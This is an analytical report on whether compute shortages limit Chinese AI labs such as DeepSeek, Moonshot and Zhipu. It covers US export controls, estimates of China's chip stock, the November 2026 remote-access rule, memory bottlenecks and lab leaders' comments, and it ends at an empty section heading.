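# The evidence that compute shortages still constrain Chinese frontier AI labs

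## What does it mean to say that compute constrains a lab?

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. A neural network is in practice a long list of numbers, called parameters, and using one means multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator does thousands of the individual multiplications at the same time. People count compute in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

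A lab needs accelerators for training, the computation that produces a model, and for inference, the computation that answers users' requests with the trained model. In training, thousands of accelerators run in parallel for weeks, adjusting the model's parameters until it predicts its training text well. Before that, the lab runs many smaller experiments to choose a design. In inference, each answer takes little compute, but the total grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. More training compute tends to give a better model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes scaling laws as the finding that performance improves predictably with parameters, training compute and data.

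Seven Chinese companies matter most here. DeepSeek is an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup with roughly 300 employees, makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax is another young company, and both it and Zhipu are now publicly traded. Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Tencent and ByteDance (owner of TikTok) are internet giants that can pay for AI with money from their other businesses. Most of the seven release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

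### The export controls up to 2025

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to supply China with advanced chips and the tools for making them. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the logic as blocking the chips, then the machinery that makes them, then that machinery's components. The outline below is based mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

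| Date | US action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for Nvidia's A100 and H100 and for advanced chipmaking tools | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Controls extend to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20, a cut-down H100 better suited to inference |
| December 2024 | China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, plus more chipmaking tools | Chinese firms lose free access to a component that modern accelerators need |
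| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | The Trump administration rescinds it in May |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Washington approves sales again in the summer; Chinese regulators raise security concerns about the chip |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 | In January 2026 case-by-case review replaces a presumption of denial |

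The April date for the H20 comes from Caixin Global (2025), and the last row from the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The memory rule closed a large gap, because Chinese firms could until then buy massive volumes of high-bandwidth memory, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Chinese labs could also rent accelerators in data centres abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted this, but it was repealed in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

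### The case that efficiency has beaten the controls

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek (2024) reported that the final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that the US company Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many, on better chips for comparable or worse results. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them (its active parameters) for each piece of text, a design called mixture-of-experts. Llama uses all of its 405 billion, about eleven times as many as V3, so this design choice alone is enough to account for the difference in GPU-hours.

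R1 followed on January 20, 2025. It was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $60 for o1-preview. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between January 24 and 27, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Investors had concluded that good AI would need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

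The same argument came back in July 2026, when Moonshot, a company of 300 people, released Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. By Moonshot's own account, it trailed only the two best US systems. A week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Axios reported the release under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. Analysts in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) took the model as a sign of the limits of US chip controls.

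The strongest argument against treating chips as the chokepoint starts from effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency with which algorithms use it. Licence rules cannot stop a lab from finding a better algorithm, and the lab with the fewest chips has the most reason to look for one. For example, Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product site, put K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of K2, the previous generation. Chinese labs have still released models close to the frontier after nearly four years of controls, so the argument concludes that chips cannot be the chokepoint that the policy assumes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues much of this, but concedes that the controls do limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

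Some of the supporting facts are weaker than they appear. According to DeepSeek's own report, its $5.576 million figure excludes all earlier research and experiments. Its cluster used H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the export rules. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) counts such exports, along with smuggling and stockpiling, among the gaps that DeepSeek exploited. On that reading, V3 shows what a good team can do when the controls have gaps. It is also disputed whether K3 shows success without advanced chips. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reported a US official's allegation that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled US models (trained on their outputs), but also reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. K3 was not especially cheap either. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga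 considers that saving nothing like the drop in costs that came with R1.

These points weaken the efficiency claim but don't settle it. The larger problem is that V3, R1 and K3 support the claim that Chinese labs do well with few chips, but offer little support for the claim that those labs have enough chips.

### When a limit binds

Let V measure how good a lab's models are, how early they appear and how many people it can serve. V depends on compute, C, and on other inputs, x (researchers, data, money and electricity). The lab maximizes V(C, x) subject to C ≤ C̄, where C̄ is the most compute it can get. Compute is a binding constraint if a higher C̄ would raise the best V the lab can attain. Economists call the gain in V from raising C̄ by one unit the shadow price of the limit. The shadow price is zero if the lab has idle accelerators, or if it would use additional ones without raising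 V.

Training and inference draw on the same C̄. A lab that manages its chips well will move them between training and inference until one more accelerator would be worth about the same to either. A shortage can therefore show up as a weaker model, a slower service or some of both, and judging a lab only by its model misses part of the shortage. After the release of K3, for instance, Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded what it could serve.

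Compute may constrain Chinese labs even if talent or money is their main problem, as people often object. Suppose V = √(C × T), where C is compute and T is the working time of good researchers. A lab with 10% more compute gets about 5% more V, and so does a lab with 10% more researcher time, so both inputs constrain it. This would change only if research needed its inputs in fixed proportions. If every experiment took exactly one chip-hour and one researcher-hour, only the scarcer input would constrain the lab, and more of the other would be useless. AI research doesn't seem to work that way, and the claim that clever engineers can make up for missing chips assumes that it doesn't. If they can, then extra chips can also make up for missing cleverness, and a lab would gain from more of either.

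The same algebra shows why high efficiency is poor evidence of plentiful compute. Write A for algorithmic efficiency, so that effective compute is A × C, and suppose that capability goes up one step with every doubling of effective compute:

V = log₂(A × C) = log₂A + log₂C

A lab with 25 units of compute and an efficiency of 4 is level with a rival that has 100 units and an efficiency of 1. If either lab doubles its chips, it gains exactly one step. The first lab's efficiency makes up for its smaller supply of compute, but doesn't reduce how much it would gain from more chips. If returns flatten faster than the formula assumes, the efficient lab would gain less from extra chips, but it would still gain something unless the curve were completely flat. Luong reports diminishing returns from making models bigger, which is a reason to expect smaller gains but not zero gains. V3 also seems to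 follow the ordinary curve. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from standard scaling formulas that a model of V3's design would need about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

Efficiency gains also spread between labs. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, and mixture-of-experts designs are now standard in both China and the US. Once a rival with four times the chips adopts the same methods, A is equal again and the rival's extra chips give it an advantage again.

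Chinese labs' work on efficiency may reflect a shortage of compute, but it isn't proof of one, because US labs also work on cheaper inference and any lab benefits from lower costs. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese labs put efficiency at the centre of their research "largely out of necessity". *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, quotes a Google DeepMind employee who says that Moonshot's system for spreading its work across chips exists because the startup did not have enough GPUs. Graylin, one of the contributors to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that scarcity in China has become "a managed condition rather than a crisis", but a lab that manages a shortage well could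 still do better with more compute.

Almost every frontier lab meets this definition, including the American ones, because nearly all of them would use more chips if they had them. Showing that the shadow price is above zero in China is therefore easy and not very informative. It is more useful to ask how large it is, and whether it is larger for Chinese labs than for their US rivals.

### Three claims that often travel together

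Someone who says that chips hold Chinese AI back may mean that the labs are short of compute, that the shortage makes their models or service worse, or that US export controls cause the shortage. The first claim can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

A lab can be short of compute without much harm to its models. It may want many more chips than it has but would gain little from them, perhaps because it has run out of good training data or good ideas. Evidence that a lab wants more chips is therefore not enough to show that compute constrains it. There must also be evidence that the shortage harms its models.

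Identifying the cause of a constraint takes still more evidence. Let B be a lab's budget, p the price of a unit of compute and Q the most compute that suppliers are able and allowed to deliver. Then C̄, the most compute the lab can get, is the smaller of B/p and Q. Export controls lower Q, and they may also raise p, since compute obtained through indirect routes tends to cost more. But a startup with a small budget could be short of chips even without controls. Chan names both export controls and limited capital as causes, and illustrates the second by comparing Alibaba, which plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, with Microsoft, which spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. This comparison is hard to interpret, because a company that cannot buy the best chips has less to spend money on.

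Q has several causes. Beijing has discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to allow. Chinese factories also have difficulty making enough advanced chips, which Chan traces to the controls, specifically the US-led restrictions on chipmaking tools. Testing the third claim requires knowing whether C̄ would be higher without the controls, and by how much, which nobody can observe.

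### What the evidence would look like if compute did not bind

Five kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and each could have turned out otherwise.

- The stock of chips, and what labs can train with it. If compute did not bind, some accelerators would stand idle, or labs would turn down chips on offer. A stock smaller than the American one proves little by itself, because a lab may own few chips for the simple reason that it needs few.
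- What the heads of the labs say. Executives with enough chips would complain about something else, such as talent, data or customers who won't pay. They also have motives to exaggerate. A shortage excuses a weak model, and complaints might help to get the controls lifted. An admission that embarrasses the speaker or worries investors is worth more.
- Trouble with Chinese-made chips, and late models. A lab with all the Nvidia chips it wanted would hardly spend months adapting its software to Huawei's, unless the government pressed it to. Its models might still be late, though. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro slipped by months because it was missing its performance targets, according to the Bloomberg reporting that The Decoder cites, and Google is not a company that one thinks of as poor in chips. A delay counts only where something ties it to compute.
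- Rationed access. A company with spare accelerators takes every customer who covers the cost. Caps on new users would be rare and would end soon after the rush of a launch. Caps that last for months, or that come with higher prices, are harder to explain without a shortage.
- The lag behind US models. Had efficiency fully made up for the missing chips, the gap should have closed, or should remain only where compute matters little. A lasting gap fits a shortage, but it also fits a habit of following, since a lab that learns largely by distilling other companies' models would trail them however many chips it had.

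## How many chips can Chinese labs use, and what limits the supply?

Nobody publishes a count of the accelerators that Chinese companies can use, so researchers have to estimate it. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, is the most detailed estimate. It adds up the chips that Chinese firms had bought, smuggled, made or rented up to about the end of 2025, and converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed.

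| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made accelerators | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk is confident only that the total has the right order of magnitude, but two checks make it more believable. A second ChinaTalk writer worked from demand instead, estimating the compute needed to train and serve China's models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. In a comment under the article, a reader cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 provides about one petaflop at 16-bit precision, so if the speech's figure is for that precision,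 it implies about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. The comment doesn't give the precision, though, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

### Nvidia chips inside China

Legal purchases are the best-documented part of the stock because the sellers are public companies. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese firms bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, another 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year when those were legal, and then almost 1.5 million H20s before the licence requirement of April 2025. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, so the H20s amount to 224,000 H100-equivalents. That figure understates their value for inference, where memory speed matters more. According to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving users.

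Market-share figures suggest a much larger supply. About 4 million accelerator cards were shipped in China in 2025, according to data from the research firm IDC that Reuters reviewed, reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Nvidia supplied an estimated 2.2 million of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips worldwide that year. Nvidia surely didn't send half of them to a country where it needed a licence for most of the year, so IDC is probably counting many weaker cards.

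The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Chinese firms had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs for AI work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. These cards are weaker than data-centre accelerators and suit simpler workloads, so a company with enough accelerators would have little reason to buy them. The purchases are therefore decent evidence of a shortage, at least for inference.

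ChinaTalk estimates that smuggling has brought in about as much compute as legal trade. Its 2024 figure of 140,000 chips comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which gave a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk simulated 200,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The median had been 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Because one case raised the estimate by 30%, the estimate is not very reliable. It is also unclear how well smuggled chips work in large clusters, since Nvidia won't service them.

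### Chinese-made accelerators

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count, with about 1.25 million Ascend chips, equivalent to 700,000 H100s. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they add only about 70,000 H100-equivalents. These figures are based on the chips' specified speeds, and Chinese chips probably fall further short of their specifications than Nvidia's do because their software is less mature.

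Estimates of Chinese output in 2026 differ by more than a factor of two:

- DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research and news company, expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators, 136% more than in 2025.
- China Money Network reports a supply of 3.5 million chips, including about a million from factories abroad, against demand of more than 5 million. The numbers probably come from the same Financial Times reporting as the figure for gaming cards.
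- An expert hosted by Deutsche Bank expects 5 million, according to Zafar (2026), in *China's Domestic Chip Shipments To Surge To 5 Million Unites This Year*.

Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or 0.59 H100s per chip. T-Head's chips average 0.15 H100s each. A supply of 3.5 million chips would therefore be equivalent to about 2 million H100s if all were like Huawei's, and about 500,000 if all were like T-Head's.

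The shortfall of at least 1.5 million chips is even harder to interpret than the supply figure. How many chips firms want depends on the price, which the estimate doesn't give, and on which chips they would accept as substitutes. Still, the shortfall suggests that Chinese factories can't supply as many chips as their customers would buy. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) supports this, citing an analyst at the bank Maybank who says that SMIC, China's top contract chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

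### Renting abroad, and the rule of November 2026

Remote access is the largest item in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain. ChinaTalk started from clusters it could identify, such as a ByteDance and Oracle project in Johor, Malaysia, and applied a multiplier for those it had missed. In a single deal, Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in Southeast Asia, according to China Money Network. If these are at least as fast as Nvidia's B200, which ChinaTalk rates at about 2.5 H100s, the lease would provide at least roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the H20s in ChinaTalk's count.

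Kok and colleagues report two newer estimates that point to a similar size. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put this overseas compute at about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Together these imply a total of about 3.3 million, at home and abroad. The Institute's figure is no higher than ChinaTalk's for an earlier date, so at least one of them is probably off.

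ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that this shouldn't matter much, and the objection looks right. In training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside one data centre, so their distance from the engineers is unimportant. But the rented chips are spread across many separate sites, so no lab can use all of them for one model. Industry experts told Asia Times that renting in Southeast Asia lets Chinese firms train models overseas and then deploy them at home.

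This was legal until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts the history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It is meant to stop firms from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, gives the fullest account of how the rule works.

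The chip supplier needs the licence, not the Chinese customer. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The same applies if the data centre serves foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, or companies from Macau or from other countries under a US arms embargo.

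"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's arithmetic speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs: Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which is low for a frontier lab. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same arithmetic speed as H100s, and the same run would have taken five months on 760. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A lab could still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, but that would help much more with inference and small experiments than with training a large model.

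Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Next Web's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026) lists two exemptions, one for companies headquartered in the United States that file monthly reports and one for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. According to Morrison Foerster, the first exemption covers only the requirement for the five countries. Oracle could apparently ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but would still need one to rent large numbers of them to Tencent.

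Lenders and suppliers reacted within days. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the kind of business most at risk, such as Megaspeed, which filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

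The rule will probably affect the growth of Chinese firms' overseas compute more than the existing stock. Before the rule appeared, the Institute for Progress projected that this compute would rise from one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The extra 1.8 million is about twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. How much of this increase Chinese firms lose depends on how many licences Washington grants and how well it enforces the rule, and it is too early to know either.

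### How this compares with the United States

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce chips equivalent to 23 million H100s in 2026, eight times ChinaTalk's total for China's entire stock. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% using the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Some of Nvidia's output goes to companies outside America, and some goes into data centres that Chinese firms rent.

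China's share of the world's compute has probably been falling. ChinaTalk compared its estimate of 2.8 million for China with a world total of 20 million, which gives a share of 14%. By July 2026 Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large data centres, running or under construction, with a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was roughly 27% of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. The Hutong and Institute for Progress figures imply 3.3 million for China, which would be 7% or 8% of that total. If US companies use two thirds of the rest, they have about eight times as much compute as Chinese companies. The two thirds is only a guess, and the calculation mixes estimators and dates, so the true ratio could easily be five or twelve.

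The difference is also large at individual sites. Only three of the 60 largest data centres are in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which is filled with its Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

China is much closer to the United States in buildings and power than in chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, which is less than 2.5 times as much. This suggests that China's shortage is more of chips than of data centres. Everlyn and colleagues describe the claim that many Chinese data centres stand empty as a lazy assumption. Even where it's true, an empty building doesn't mean that chips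 are sitting unused.

### What causes the shortage?

Money is not the main limit for the largest companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could together spend around $104 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to China Money Network. If they spent a third of that on Nvidia's B300s, at the roughly $40,000 each that Epoch AI assumes, they would get about 870,000 chips. Even if each B300 counts as only 2.5 H100s, ChinaTalk's figure for the older B200, that would be 2.2 million H100-equivalents in one year, about three quarters of ChinaTalk's entire count. But the Maybank analyst expects startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most from the new rule, because they would have to rent computing capacity from their rivals.

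US export limits are the first thing stopping the large companies from making such a purchase. The B300 far exceeds those limits, and since November it has also been difficult to rent.

Lifting the licence requirements wouldn't give Chinese firms everything they want, though, because Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone. The best evidence is the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation chip that complies with the export rules. Chinese companies have ordered $70 billion worth of them, and Nvidia can fill about 1% of the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. The order is for 6 million chips, and buyers expect tens of thousands by early 2027, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). Customers often over-order in a shortage to get a bigger allocation, so real demand is probably lower. Export licences can't be the direct cause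 of this shortfall, but they may well be an indirect one, since firms that could buy B300s would be unlikely to order 6 million workstation chips.

Washington and Beijing both limited H20 sales after the US allowed them again in the summer of 2025. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* reports that US officials approved only limited quantities. Beijing also urged domestic companies to avoid the chip, which made it increasingly hard to obtain, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm.

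The H200 is a clearer case, because the Trump administration said in December 2025 that it would approve sales. The Institute for Progress rates the chip as almost six times as powerful as the H20. Asia Times reports that Chinese authorities responded by asking large technology companies to consider domestic chips first. Early in 2026 Reuters and others reported that regulators had let several companies, including DeepSeek and ByteDance, buy H200s, but there was no official announcement, according to Invest in China's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market*. In August TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) described H200 shipments into China as still "highly uncertain". By November Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip to China, despite having some US licences.

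Kok and colleagues also cite a Reuters report of November 5 that Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the chips got there lawfully, the US government had already allowed their export. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the shipment equals about 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than all the foreign chips Chinese firms had legally bought, by ChinaTalk's count. Admitting the shipment would raise the stock inside China by about a third. This is the strongest evidence against blaming the whole shortage on US controls.

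The Chinese government turned the H200s away, but that doesn't mean the labs have enough chips. The labs wanted to buy them. The government's reasons for refusing include building up domestic chipmakers and reducing dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Its caution is partly a reaction to US export controls. The Reuters report in Khaleej Times links the push for domestic chips to successive rounds of US restrictions. Without those restrictions, Beijing would have had less reason to refuse the H200s, although it might still have favoured Chinese suppliers.

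Chinese factories have so far been unable to expand quickly enough for domestic production to fill the gap. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes access to advanced chip manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory and packaging as "severely constrained". The state reportedly coordinates who gets the scarce factory capacity, giving Huawei priority, according to Sinolytics' *Chinese GPU industry*.

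Epoch AI identifies memory as the tightest limit at present. A modern accelerator has stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the part that does the arithmetic, because ordinary memory can't deliver data fast enough. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the US controls of December 2024 took effect, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its breakdown of Huawei's output for the year shows how little of it depends on Chinese HBM:

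| Memory | Ascend chips, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The memory controls have therefore needed about two years to take full effect, and Huawei's growth in 2025 and 2026 is a poor guide to 2027. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce only about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if China smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could produce itself in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

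US policy causes most of these limits on production. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites. Huawei evidently preferred foreign suppliers when it could get them. US controls now restrict the memory. They also restrict Chinese firms' use of overseas chip factories, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* explains. Factories abroad are making about a million chips for Chinese designers in 2026, which suggests that the factory restrictions have gaps, but the November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to work with TSMC.

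The controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly. Making smaller transistors requires advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the US restricts their sale to China. SMIC can partly make up for this by printing each layer in several passes on older machines, but this is slower, costs more and carries more risk. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

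US controls are only partly responsible for the limited supply. China's memory makers were behind before the controls on HBM, and having the right tools wouldn't have guaranteed good yields. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow fast, with the main bottleneck shifting from memory to the speed of Huawei's chips by 2028. Lithography, which the US controls affect most directly, would then be a larger part of the problem than it is now. The US may tighten its controls before then. It is considering new curbs on sales of chipmaking equipment and AI memory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

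## What do the heads of Chinese labs say is holding them back?

The people who run Chinese labs know best what they would do with more chips, which estimates of the chip stock can't show. Several of them spoke about this in 2026. Most named compute as a limit, but some put other limits ahead of it.

### Two panels in Beijing

On January 10, 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held AGI-Next, a Beijing summit on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can. The moderator of the closing panel asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20% and called that optimistic, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. According to Business Today's *‘Stretched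 thin’* (2026), Bloomberg reported that he gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs.

Lin's first reason was compute. He said that the US had ten to a hundred times as much, and that OpenAI and others put much of theirs into next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. Estimates of national stocks imply a ratio of about eight, which is close to the low end of Lin's range but far below the high end, so he may have been exaggerating, or comparing individual labs instead of countries.

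The 20% figure is weak evidence about compute, because Lin also mentioned the American head start and Americans' greater willingness to take risks, and because any company that starts from behind has poor odds of leading the world within five years. By Lin's account, Alibaba caused a little of its own chip problem. In 2021 its chip team asked him whether AI models would still use the Transformer (the neural-network design behind nearly all language models) in three years, which is about how long a new chip takes to develop. Lin didn't dare to commit to an answer. The answer turned out to be yes, and he regrets not having pushed harder.

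Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, came closest to denying that compute is the main limit. He thought it highly likely that a Chinese company would lead. He listed hardware, especially lithography, and Chinese businesses' reluctance to pay for AI among the obstacles, but said "More important are subjective factors" (as translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). He meant that too few people in China will bet on unproven ideas. He said Chinese teams can reproduce a method within months and with few GPUs once somebody has shown that it works, but put much less effort into problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows yet what will work.

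Yao's view deserves some weight because he has seen a leading US lab from the inside. But it mostly explains why Chinese labs follow instead of leading, and a lab can be short of both chips and bold researchers. A chip shortage may also push labs toward proven methods, because a lab that uses most of its chips to serve customers has few left for experiments that will probably fail. Yao himself blames the economic environment, the business environment and culture.

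Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said in his keynote that the gap with the United States "might still be widening". The reason he gave was that most American models are closed, and he thought Chinese success with open models makes people in China feel better about the gap than they should. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported the speakers' pessimism together with their complaints about export controls, which makes Tang's remark look as if it were about chips.

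On the panel, Tang called brute-force scaling "the dumbest way" to raise the upper limit of intelligence and asked whether a tiny improvement justifies spending one or two billion dollars. But he also said that scaling still brings value and that Zhipu would probably keep doing it in 2026. His doubts about the spending suit Zhipu, which can hardly afford it. Zhipu's share listing and MiniMax's together raised a little over $1 billion in the same week as the summit. The remark about the widening gap is more credible, because new shareholders would hardly have wanted to hear it.

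One China analyst suggested that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia's H200, according to Semafor. Washington had agreed to the sales a month earlier. The analyst's suggestion is plausible, and lobbying would give the speakers a reason to exaggerate the harm from a chip shortage. But a company lobbies for H200s because it wants them, so the labs would still have been short of chips. There is also little sign of lobbying in the translated discussion. The clearest request to the government came from Tang, who asked for a better climate for innovation and fewer delivery obligations, not for chips.

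A second panel met at the Zhongguancun Forum on March 27. The speakers were Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Zhang Peng of Zhipu, Xia Lixue of Infinigence, and Luo Fuli, who heads the MiMo models at the phone maker Xiaomi. Trivium China's *China's AI leaders warn of compute crunch* (2026) reports that they warned of a compute shortage. Infinigence sells AI computing infrastructure, so talk of a shortage is good for Xia's business. The other three work for companies that need the compute, and their most likely motive for exaggerating would be to excuse weaker models.

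### The leaked DeepSeek transcript

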